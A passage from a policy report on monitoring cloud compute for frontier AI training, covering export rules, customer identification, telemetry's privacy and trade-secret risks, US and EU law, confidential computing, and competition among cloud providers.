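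Tan foresaw that if only foreign data centres were restricted, Chinese companies might rent in the United States instead. The November rule appears to create that incentive. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), but the rule addresses only one of the two routes Tan describes, renting abroad. Chinese companies could still get the compute from US data centres, where Washington can see more.

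CNAS focuses more on what the government knows than on who should have access. Its article describes cloud computing as the main platform for frontier AI and calls for better oversight of how it is used. A government could accept this argument and still allow most Chinese customers, as long as providers identified them and reported large users.

Heim and Egan proposed much the same in 2023. They wanted identity checks for very large users and a ban only for organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign parties. Providers would report every six months how much compute they had supplied to smaller users in each region, so that the government could notice a sudden rise in demand from China. The government could tighten the rules later if the models proved dangerous.

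The case for identifying large customers is therefore stronger than the case for excluding them. Identification preserves the intelligence value and bargaining power that opponents of a ban don't want to lose, and a ban would require it anyway. But most of the work would fall to providers, since Tan notes that BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware controls.

### California's vetoed duty on cluster operators

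California came closest to imposing a general duty on providers to ask customers about training. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section applied to anyone who operated a large computing cluster. The bill defined such a cluster by its network speed and a peak performance of at least 10²⁰ operations a second.

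The duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which initially meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat the assessment and confirm the information each time the customer used that much compute
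- keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with the times of access
- keep records of its checks for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run models

SB 1047 would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones. It also addressed all four questions to some extent, but the operator would have had to assess what the customer *intended* to do, not what the chips did. The operator could have done this by asking the customer good questions before the job began. A customer that said it would run a chatbot and then trained a model might have got past the assessment, although the records would have helped an investigator afterwards.

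The shutdown duty would have required more preparation, because an operator would have needed to know which machines a customer was using at any moment, even if the customer had rented them through several accounts.

### Laws that apply to developers

California's SB 53, which replaced the vetoed bill in 2025, left out the section on cluster operators. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act also places its duties on developers. Neither law requires a compute provider to identify its customers or monitor their workloads. Google has duties under SB 53 because it develops frontier models, and it would have the same duties if it rented all its chips.

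The EU AI Act uses the word "provider" for the company that develops an AI model and puts it on the market. A cloud company that only rents out hardware is not a provider in this sense and has no duty under the Act to confirm the developer's compute figure.

A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report annual totals for figures such as electricity use and data traffic. These totals cover the whole facility and are not broken down by customer.

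China regulates AI mainly through the companies that offer AI services to the public, which must follow content rules and register certain algorithms. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, also requires companies that offer cloud services or server hosting to obtain customers' real identities, and forbids them to serve anyone who refuses. This duty applies however much computing power a customer uses, and the provider doesn't have to ask what the customer is computing.

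## What does monitoring mean for customers' privacy and trade secrets?

Most laws in force require providers to report who their customers are and how many chips they have. Workload classification would add an ongoing record of what the chips do. Objections to this record reflect three separate interests, which people tend to group together as "privacy".

People who talk to a chatbot want their conversations kept private, and the company that built it wants to keep its methods from competitors. Both may also object to the government watching them, whatever it would find. A monitoring scheme can protect one of these interests and damage another. For example, in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) want monitoring firmware on chips to collect only a limited set of information, such as snapshots of a model's weights, and not the training data. That would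 protect the people whose data the developer used. But the weights are probably the developer's most valuable secret, since anyone who copies them has the model.

The table shows roughly how each kind of monitoring affects the three interests.

| What the provider collects | Users' personal data | Developer's trade secrets | Freedom from state surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity records | Nothing about users, but home addresses and ID numbers of owners and directors | Ownership and investors | Links activity to named people |
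| Billing records | Almost nothing | Scale and timing of projects | Shows who is building large models |
| Power and network readings | Little at low speed, possibly more at high speed | Efficiency, model design, stage of work | A continuous record of activity |
| Code, weights and data | Potentially everything | Everything | The deepest intrusion |

US and EU law both define a trade secret as information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. This definition can cover the size and date of a training run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) warns that governments could use hardware monitoring meant for the largest models to surveil individuals who use the same chips for legitimate purposes.

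### Is telemetry harmless because it has no content?

Heim and colleagues describe the data needed for classification and compute accounting as "non-confidential information". The label seems fair in that a power meter doesn't record words, but numbers alone can reveal a secret.

Take the total compute used to train a model. For a dense model it is about 6 × parameters × tokens, and a common rule of thumb, from DeepMind's 2022 research on a model called Chinchilla, is 20 training tokens per parameter. If a competitor learned that a developer had spent 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations on one model, it could work out the size:

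8.6 × 10²⁵ = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters), so parameters ≈ 850 billion

Assuming 40 tokens per parameter, which is close to the ratio for Llama 3.1 405B, the model would have about 600 billion parameters. The competitor would then have a decent estimate of the model's size, which many developers keep secret, and the billing dates would suggest when to expect the release.

More detailed readings reveal more. Jiang and colleagues' network records showed the timing of each training step, from which an expert can tell how efficiently the developer trains. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the architecture and weights of neural networks from physical signals. They also cite two studies that reconstructed users' text from the internal routing of "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model. The parts depend on the token, so a record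 of the route reveals a lot about the text. Internet traffic can also leak information. In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University inferred the topic of more than half of an AI assistant's encrypted answers from the sizes of the data packets.

Specialists carried out these attacks, and nobody has shown that a cloud company could do the same with the readings it takes for billing and maintenance. How much it could learn depends largely on how often it takes them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings per chip per second, so a node with eight chips would produce 1,152 bits a second at 16 bits per reading. If the node writes 5,000 tokens a second for its users, and each token carries only one bit of information because AI text is fairly predictable, the answers contain 5,000 bits a second. The readings therefore can't hold a full transcript, although they might reveal smaller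 facts, such as how busy the service is.

This reassurance doesn't hold for a fast probe. Even at its reduced rate, the probe in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment took tens of thousands of readings a second from one chip, easily enough to carry the text. The readings don't necessarily contain the text, but counting bits can't rule out that they do.

The claim that telemetry is harmless is therefore about right for users' privacy when the provider relies on chip-hours and slow meters. It is unproven for users' privacy when the readings are fast, and wrong for trade secrets. A provider should use the slowest readings that are sufficient for monitoring. Kimpson and colleagues needed only two readings a second from a meter for a whole simulated data centre. Such a meter would combine the activity of thousands of users.

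### Lu's argument from the Fourth Amendment

The most detailed constitutional argument against intrusive monitoring comes from Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant for a search. Lu examines four things that decide whether a customer could rely on it:

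1. The provider has to be acting for the government, since the Amendment doesn't restrict private companies. Several appeals courts have held that internet companies are not government agents when they scan for child sexual abuse material. US law makes them report what they find but doesn't make them look. A law that compelled a provider to inspect its customers' data would be different.
2. The customer must have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encrypting data to locking a container, and argues that a customer who encrypts has deliberately shut the provider out.
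3. The information must fall outside the third-party doctrine, under which people lose protection for what they voluntarily reveal to others, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu concludes that the doctrine probably covers the amount of compute a customer bought and its usage logs, but not encrypted content.
4. The customer must not have consented. Courts disagree on whether accepting a company's terms of service counts. Lu finds that the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data, and that none announces that the company will monitor content for law enforcement.

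Not everyone accepts the second step. Lu cites the law professor Orin Kerr, who argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language, which has never given anyone a right to stop the police from translating it. Others reply that anyone can learn a foreign language, but only someone with the key can read an encrypted message.

Lu also raises a problem for automatic classifiers. When the government relies on a private party's search, it needs a warrant to look further than that party did. Appeals courts disagree on whether officers may open a file without a warrant if software flagged it but no employee viewed it. If a classifier flags a job and an official then examines the job's data without a warrant, the official may be carrying out a new search. Having an employee review each flagged job first reduces that risk.

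The Supreme Court has since narrowed the third-party doctrine. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a bank robbery had obtained a suspect's phone location from Google. The Court held 6–3 that this was a search, even though the suspect had let Google collect the data, because he had not "truly shared" it in the ordinary sense. In *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, Paul, Weiss expects disputes over other kinds of cloud data to follow.

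*Chatrie* probably leaves Lu's third step intact. The Court again contrasted location records with phone numbers and bank records, and a bill for chip-hours looks much more like a bank record than a map of someone's movements. It is less clear how the ruling applies to second-by-second telemetry. A customer doesn't hand over its power draw for someone to analyse, and the Court rejected the argument that two hours of data were too little to matter. But the power draw of a company's cluster reveals very little about anyone's private life.

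Courts have already considered energy readings, though only from homes. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they used a thermal camera to detect heat from lamps for growing cannabis. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city searched its residents' homes when its smart meters recorded electricity use every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable because the city wasn't looking for crimes. A data centre has less protection than a home, and a compute provider owns the data centre it monitors. Still, both courts held that collecting the readings was a search, even though the readings contained no words.

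### Compelled speech and compelled decryption

Lu's other argument is one the provider could raise. The First Amendment protects the right not to speak, so the government needs a justification for making a company report something. Courts are lenient about commercial facts, and under *Zauderer* (1985) the government may require a disclosure that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

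Lu thinks a report of how much compute a customer used, and when, would pass. A report on whether the customer's model could help hackers might not, because the provider would have to make an uncertain judgement. The US rule proposed in 2024 relied partly on such judgements, since it covered models with capabilities that could aid malicious cyber activity.

A report that a job is "probably training" falls somewhere between the two. Lu cites an appeals court that accepted conclusions driven by facts as factual, which suggests that a classification would count as factual too. The provider would be safer if it reported the readings and the classifier's error rate and let the authority draw the conclusion.

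The argument about decryption goes further. Customers of the large clouds can hold their own encryption keys, so a provider ordered to examine their data would first have to write software to get in. Lu argues that this would be compelled speech:

1. Courts have treated some computer code as speech since the 1990s, including encryption software.
2. A provider's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy, so it is not merely functional.
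3. Forcing the provider to write a back door would make it contradict that commitment.
4. The government would therefore need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. National security is a compelling interest, but a back door into every customer's data is far too broad, and malicious users could get round it.

In 2016, the courts nearly had to decide whether the FBI could force Apple to write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and the case ended without a ruling.

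### The best reply to Lu

Lu's constitutional objections apply mainly to detailed workload verification and to rules about what a model can do, which most monitoring proposals don't need. Heim and colleagues' scheme, for example, relies on billing, power and network records, and by Lu's analysis the government can probably require reports of these. If the records made an authority suspicious enough, it could ask a judge for a warrant to see more.

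Banking offers a precedent for routine reports. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld requirements that banks keep records and report large cash transactions. But providers also have rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. A compute law should give providers the same chance for review.

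The compelled-speech argument is weaker because decryption software mainly performs a function rather than expressing ideas. That distinction became more important in February 2026, when Krause (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that purely functional code with no expressive use is not protected speech. The case, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, concerned files for 3D-printed guns. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improves companies' chances of protection for their code, but only where judges find it expressive enough. Defense Distributed, which lost, asked the Supreme Court in August to settle the matter, arguing in its *Petition and Appendix* (2026) that the appeals courts are now split.

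Since 1994, Congress has also required telephone companies to build networks that the police can wiretap, although it exempted them from decrypting messages when they don't have the keys. The better objection to back doors is the practical one that thieves and foreign spies could use them too. That would seriously harm developers even if the Constitution allowed back doors.

### The Stored Communications Act

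The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may restrict US providers more than the Constitution does. It covers companies that offer the public electronic communications or remote storage and processing, which seems to include companies that rent out servers. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* forbids these companies to share the contents of stored messages, or to give customer records to a government agency, unless an exception such as the customer's consent applies.

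Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that a chatbot's prompts and answers are "contents", so investigators need a warrant to get them from the AI company. Federal agents seem to agree, since they have obtained warrants for users' data held by both OpenAI and xAI. If the AI company keeps its logs on rented servers, the same protection should probably apply to the cloud company's copy.

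Chip-hours and power readings have less protection than contents because they are records. The Act lets a provider give them to a private body, such as an independent organisation that compares records from several providers. To get records from an unwilling provider, investigators generally need a court order based on specific facts about a criminal investigation, though a subpoena is enough for basic details such as names and payment methods. Routine reports to the Commerce Department are neither disclosures to a private body nor responses to a court order or subpoena, so Congress would need to create an exception or providers would have to obtain consent in their contracts. This may be one reason for the Cloud Security Act, the bill that would permit providers to report suspected misuse.

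The Act's ban on giving records to a "governmental entity" covers only US authorities, so a provider could voluntarily share records of a customer's chip-hours with the European Commission more easily than with the US government. The Act also doesn't protect in-house compute, because a company that trains its own models on its own clusters isn't offering a service to the public. A proposal published by Lawfare would update the Act's definition of "processing services" to reflect modern systems.

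### When a US provider reports on a European customer

EU data-protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects people, not companies. The number of chips a German company rents is normally not personal data, but the name, email address and IP address of the engineer who ordered them are. According to Lu, the US rule proposed in 2024 would have made providers report a foreign customer's name, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

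Suppose the rule had taken effect and a German developer trained a covered model on a US provider's cluster in Frankfurt. The provider would have run into several difficulties:

- The GDPR requires a legal basis for sharing personal data. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or national law, so the provider would have to argue that it had a legitimate interest that outweighed the engineers' interests.
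- A foreign authority's order is not enough to justify sending personal data outside the EU. The transfer needs an international agreement or another ground in the GDPR.
- The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes cloud providers guard non-personal data held in the EU against foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. This can include trade secrets.

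The provider would risk a GDPR fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it filed the report, and would break US law if it didn't. An order to read the chatbot's logs would be worse, because a cloud company may process its customer's user data only on the customer's instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise.

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute, lets American investigators demand data that a US provider controls abroad. Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Data Privacy*, describes it as a response to foreign privacy laws that threatened to cut off access to evidence. The Act concerns particular investigations, not routine reports. Whether investigators get the data can also depend on how the provider has built its cloud. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* distinguishes between clouds that scatter data across countries, keep it in one country, or leave it with a separate trustee,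 and argues that the same US powers lead to different results in each. With a European trustee, the US company might not control the records, but it might also be unable to monitor the cluster.

A provider could avoid most of the GDPR problem by reporting only the company's name, the number of chips, the dates and the estimated operations. That would not settle the Data Act question or reassure the customer. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. It would probably be better for the EU itself to require reports on European customers and share totals with the US government under an agreement.

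### Proving one fact and nothing else

Neither billing records nor power readings can show whether a developer tested its model before release. Confidential computing might let the developer prove this without revealing the model. Suppose a regulator requires a particular cybersecurity evaluation:

1. The regulator approves the test program and records its fingerprint, a short number calculated from the code. Any change to the code gives a different fingerprint.
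2. The customer starts the program in the protected area of a server. The hardware calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is the attestation.
3. The customer checks the attestation and releases the key to its encrypted weights, which only the protected area can now read.
4. The program runs the evaluation and issues a signed certificate with the fingerprints of the test and the weights, the date, and whether the test finished.
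5. The regulator checks the signatures against the manufacturer's published certificates.

The regulator learns that a model with a certain fingerprint completed the approved test. Neither the regulator nor the provider sees the weights, the training data or the model's answers. Whether to include the score in the certificate is a separate decision.

The developer could still test one model and release another. To prevent this, the chatbot's servers would have to attest to their weights as well, and the fingerprints would have to match. Even a small update to the model changes the fingerprint, so someone would have to decide which updates need a new test. More generally, Baker and colleagues point out that proof of compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule reduces the risk.

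### What is available in 2026

Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell the basic technology, confidential computing, and Google's documentation recommends it for AI. Nvidia has supported it on its data-centre GPUs since the H100. A customer can therefore run a model in a protected area and check an attestation of the software. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype of the certificate scheme, which ran standard benchmarks on a small open model.

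Verifying a frontier training run this way is still a research problem. Baker and colleagues list the unsolved problems, including how to confirm what code a chip is running when the operator tries to hide it, and how to check that the chip's physical design has no hidden flaws. They also expect that some existing chips would need replacing. Reuel and colleagues also list verifying training data and compute workloads, and making audits that outsiders can verify, as open problems in the field.

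Attestations are not fully secure. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected servers and forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud customer doesn't normally have, so a provider can put some trust in a customer's attestation. A developer with its own data centre does have access, so attestation is least reliable for in-house compute, where a regulator has the fewest other sources of information.

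### Protected modes hide what classifiers need

Confidential computing can also make workload classification harder. According to Nvidia's H100 documentation, the full confidential mode disables performance counters because an attacker could use them to learn about the job. A separate developer mode keeps the counters on but turns the security protections off. A provider that wants the most direct count of operations would have to ask the customer to give up those protections. Nvidia's choice is also good evidence that detailed telemetry poses a risk to confidentiality.

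Without the counters, the provider would still know the chip-hours and could measure power from outside the protected area. It could also measure how much data the nodes send each other and when, even if encryption hides the content. This information may be enough to recognise a large training run. The provider would need the counters more for measuring compute precisely or separating the parts of a mixed job.

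Better engineering can't remove all of the conflict between monitoring and confidentiality. The brief dip in power that helped Gargiulo and Kulp recognise training is the kind of leak that security engineers try to close. Closing it would make the classifier worse, but if a provider installs fast probes to keep the classifier working, customers have less reason to believe the provider's promises of confidentiality.

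The protected hardware could count the operations itself and sign only the total. Lu supports such mechanisms, which could also report where the work took place. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually give the most exact verification, but see severe security problems, such as suppliers that one side doesn't trust. Until these are solved, a provider could let large customers use the protected mode if they accept slow power and network readings taken from outside.

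### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it protects best | What monitoring loses |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | Individuals and small companies | Small parts of a split training run |
| Short retention | Users and developers, against later demands for data | Evidence for slow investigations |
| Reports only on reasonable suspicion | Honest customers, against the state | Split runs that look harmless to each provider |
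| Independent audit | All three interests, if the auditor has full access | Money, and another party sees the data |
| Limits on reuse | Trade secrets and freedom from surveillance | Very little |

A high threshold protects ordinary people's privacy more than any other measure. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in 90 days takes 3,800 H100s, which nobody rents for a personal project. Baker and colleagues would restrict verification to users of thousands of high-end chips for several months. But a search for split runs has to include jobs below the threshold, and a legislature can lower the threshold once the system exists.

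Stored data can attract legal demands, as Google's location data did. According to Pfefferkorn, demands for everyone's location near a crime scene grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received. Google then changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply. For the 32,768-chip order, nine readings per chip per second come to about 25 billion a day. A compute provider could similarly delete these detailed readings after, say, 30 days, unless it has flagged the customer or the customer has appealed. It could keep daily totals for three years, which would be enough to add up a split run but would reveal far less about how the developer works.

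Requiring reasonable suspicion before any report protects honest customers well, but it weakens detection the most because it can miss runs split across providers. Sending only coded totals to a central body would keep some of that protection.

Limits on reusing the data offer the best tradeoff, because they protect customers without reducing what the monitor can detect. A law could allow the data to be used only for enforcing AI rules and keep it from tax investigators, immigration officers and the provider's own sales staff. A promise of confidentiality from the US government would have some legal force. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to protect.

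Customers can't see whether anyone keeps to these limits, so an auditor would have to check, and could do so without seeing most of the readings by examining a log of who looked at which customer's readings and why. Baker and colleagues add that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action taken through the monitoring system. Bernabei and colleagues expected the big AI companies to resist less than privacy critics feared, noting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called in the Senate for an international agency to verify compute. But supporting an agency in principle is easier than letting it take readings from one's own cluster, and whether a developer agreed to that would probably depend on who else could see the readings.

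## What does monitoring mean for competition?

Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and all four also develop their own AI models. A law that made compute providers monitor their customers would give these competitors a reason to study Anthropic's work, and perhaps the power to interrupt it. Monitoring could also cost small providers proportionally more than large ones, and it could drive customers to countries that don't require it.

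### What a competitor could learn

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has investigated what cloud companies already know about AI developers. It ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report, describes a large flow of sensitive information to the cloud companies:

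- At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data.
- One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends and updates about the developer's customers.
- One compared its view of a developer's future infrastructure needs to a crystal ball.
- At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

FTC staff write that cloud companies may learn more by "monitoring, analyzing, and collecting information from their AI customers", for example through usage metrics. One company in the study described a risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

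The companies' information goes only up to September 2024, and the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, dissented from part of the report. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) describes the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain.

The study is strong evidence that cloud companies want to know their partners' plans, but weaker evidence about monitoring, because much of the information came from contracts, meetings and engineers who worked inside the partner company. Amazon can probably learn more from Anthropic's financial reports than from its power draw. Monitoring would matter more for a developer that has no partnership with its provider, because the provider currently learns little about it beyond its bill.

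A provider may also learn more from the questions it asks customers than from its readings. Customers declare what they are about to do, and a customer that has to explain a flagged workload may have to describe how it trains its new model. A competitor could only guess at these things from power readings. Customers could instead send their declarations to an outside body, which would give the provider only what its classifier needs, such as the expected kind of job and number of chips.

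### Refusing capacity in the name of compliance

FTC staff suggest that a cloud company with a stake in one AI developer might consider limiting compute for others. Their evidence is that in 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) cites the FTC for a stronger claim, that one large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a large AI partner. The FTC's published text supports only the weaker conclusion that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers may at times have left less compute for everyone else. A shortage of chips could have had that effect even if no cloud company wanted to harm a competitor.

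A monitoring duty would let providers refuse capacity for other reasons and call it compliance. Amazon is unlikely to do this to Anthropic, which accounts for about a fifth of its cloud order backlog, but it would lose little by suspending a small developer whose model competed with Amazon's. SpaceX wouldn't need this excuse to cut off Anthropic, because from 2027 it can end their agreements on 90 days' notice.

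Statistics would rarely expose this kind of abuse, because each provider has so few large customers. Suppose a provider has 20 of them, including five competitors, and suspends two competitors and one other customer. A provider that picked three customers at random would suspend at least two competitors 14% of the time, so the pattern alone would be weak evidence of abuse. A regulator would have to examine the individual cases. This is another reason to let a public authority decide on suspensions, except in emergencies.

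### Separation, neutrality and internal barriers

Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, has drafted a federal bill that would address these conflicts of interest. Any company that rents out cloud infrastructure would have 12 months to give up its AI models, AI applications and online software, though it could still use AI to run its own operations. The separated companies could not share directors or staff. Amazon Web Services (AWS) would then have no model of its own to protect when it monitored Anthropic.

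The bill exempts in-house compute, however, so Google could sell its cloud business and keep training Gemini in its own data centres. Separation would therefore not provide an independent monitor for the roughly half of frontier compute that is already in-house.

The bill's wording might also clash with a monitoring duty. It forbids a cloud company from holding a "beneficial interest" in an AI business, which it defines to include access to competitively sensitive information. A provider that monitored OpenAI closely would have such information, so on a literal reading the monitoring could break the law. Congress would need to add an exception for compliance data.

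Separation seems out of proportion if the only goal is fair monitoring. Microsoft would have to split its Azure cloud from its online Office software, which has little to do with training runs. Ramzanali has broader reasons for wanting separation, including the two-thirds of the cloud market that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold. But Congress didn't pass the bills on digital markets that a House subcommittee considered after its 2020 investigation, so a monitoring scheme that depended on separation might not start for a long time.

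Neutrality rules would restrict how the companies behave without breaking them up. Ramzanali's version would require providers to offer similar customers the same access, prices and quality of service. Providers could not favour their partners when chips are scarce, or use non-public information about a customer's cloud use for business decisions, except to provide or improve their cloud services. Anyone harmed could sue for three times the damage.

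The limit on using information directly addresses the concern about monitoring, because it would stop Amazon's model developers from using Anthropic's power readings to time a release. But the exception is wide enough that a provider could still use a customer's readings to plan data centres, which is what the "crystal ball" in the FTC's study was for. A customer would also find it hard to prove that a competitor based a decision on the customer's readings rather than on a good guess.

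The EU is about to apply a similar limit to two of the largest providers. On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as the first cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts very large digital platforms. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, reports that Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply and that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Article 6(2) of the Act bans a designated company from using its business customers' non-public data to compete with them. The ban includes data inferred from those customers' activity, so it should cover conclusions drawn from telemetry.

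The Commission did not designate Google's cloud as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, and it is still investigating how well the Act suits cloud computing. But AWS and Azure, which it did designate, had not met the Act's usual criteria for users and revenue either, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission could therefore designate other providers in the same way.

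Internal barriers are the quickest option, because a provider can set them up without new legislation. A separate compliance team would hold the readings and declarations, and neither the sales staff nor the model developers could see them. Experience in banking suggests that such barriers need outside supervision. In 2003, ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their bankers had influenced supposedly independent research analysts. The FTC's study gives a milder example. At least one cloud company had stated publicly that its investment in an AI developer was separate from the developer's spending on its cloud, but internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked.

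In 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission that it would not use independent sellers' non-public data in its own retail business, and agreed to let a trustee monitor its compliance. A similar arrangement for compute, with a legal limit on data use and an auditor who can check the access logs, would address most of the concern about leaked plans at much lower cost than a break-up. It would do less about unfair refusals, which customers need a way to appeal.

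### What compliance would cost a small provider

Many compliance costs are fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small provider's spending. A provider needs lawyers, identity checks, a tested classifier and staff to review flags, whether it has one large customer or fifty. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found a similar pattern in banking. They reported in 2016 that compliance took up about 9% of non-interest expenses at community banks with less than $100 million in assets, but about 3% at those with $1 billion to $10 billion.

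Heim and colleagues would address this by setting the threshold so high that only a few companies have to do anything. To see how well this works, suppose a monitoring programme costs a provider $5 million a year, a figure chosen for illustration and not estimated by any provider. The table compares that cost with the price of the smallest 90-day order that would reach each threshold, again assuming 34% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

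| Threshold | Smallest order | Value of the order | $5 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 38,000 H100s | $164 million | 3% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,800 H100s | $16 million | 30% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 380 H100s | $1.6 million | About 300% |

Heim and colleagues are right about a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, because any provider that can fill such an order can afford to check the customer, and smaller providers have no duty to do so. At the EU's threshold, a small provider might turn down its first large customer because the checks would use up its profit. That customer would probably go to a hyperscaler. Amazon and Microsoft each have more than $100 billion a year in cloud revenue, according to Ramzanali, so $5 million would be less than 0.005% of either company's cloud revenue.

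The third row shows a conflict between protecting small providers and detecting split training runs. Seferis and Fist's method needs records of jobs as small as 10²⁴ FLOP. Requiring every provider with such a job to run a full monitoring programme would burden far more than a few companies. A two-level duty would avoid this by having small providers submit only the billing records they already keep, which the central body would match. Only providers with very large customers would need a classifier, and they could share the cost of developing one.

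The customer-identification rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 did not have this protection, because it covered even a provider whose largest customer rented ten chips. Some commenters questioned whether the president's orders authorized the rule. Ramzanali also cites objections from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for Democracy & Technology that the reports it would require on AI training did not address proven risks and would be hard to administer. None of these objections concerned the cost of identifying customers, which may be modest for a provider that already does credit checks.

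Ramzanali would have Congress order the department to finish the identification rule without the training reports, the part most needed for compute accounting. All providers would still bear the rule's fixed cost. Ramzanali's bill also has no minimum company size, on the grounds that small businesses play no meaningful role in the cloud market and that new entrants should meet the same standards. This argument is reasonable for neutrality rules, which mostly prohibit conduct, but weaker for monitoring, which a company has to staff and pay for.

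Under the November 2026 export rule, a provider's nationality can matter as much as its size. The rule exempts American companies, so a Malaysian cloud company that wants advanced chips faces a delay and a risk of refusal that Microsoft avoids. The exemption does not depend on how well either company checks its customers.

### Will customers move abroad?

It is too early to tell from the November rule whether customers move to avoid checks. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence, so most of those customers have not yet had to move.

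Even after February, the rule will be an imperfect test of whether monitoring drives customers away. It restricts who can use the chips, whereas a monitoring scheme would let customers stay as long as they accept checks. A Chinese company also couldn't avoid the rule by moving from a data centre in Malaysia to one in Thailand, because the rule applies to the chips in either country. But it could rent inside the United States, use sites with fewer than about 760 H100s, or switch to chips that US rules don't control. Growth in any of these after February would suggest that customers are moving to get around the rule.

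Some customers do move, including the Chinese companies that rented chips in Indonesia and Japan and the Israeli military unit that reportedly moved its data off Microsoft's cloud. But moving stored data is easier than moving an AI developer's whole operation. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to transfer its services to Azure, and the FTC found signs in OpenAI's public code that the transfer was still under way 17 months later. A developer that had already written software for several clouds could move much faster.

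An honest customer has little reason to leave over price. If a provider passed on $5 million in monitoring costs to a single customer with a $142 million order, the price would rise by about 3.5%. Customers that worry about secrecy may care more about who sees their readings than about the price, and they might pay extra to avoid a provider that competes with them. Customers with a training run to hide have the strongest reason to move, so even a small amount of relocation is a problem for enforcement.

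Competition authorities are trying to make it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. In July 2025, a UK inquiry recommended that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) consider special regulation for the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft. In March 2026, the CMA decided not to investigate either company for such regulation for now and accepted voluntary commitments instead (Macfarlanes, *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*). *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both companies have since dropped fees for customers who move their data to another provider and have begun to connect their data centres directly to competitors', starting with Google's. The CMA will review progress again in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation.

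Easier switching protects honest developers by letting them leave a provider that misuses their data or treats them unfairly, but it also helps dishonest ones leave before a check is complete or split their work between providers. Regulators can still pursue easier switching, but the more freely customers can move, the more monitoring depends on providers comparing their records and governments applying similar rules.

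### Agreement between governments

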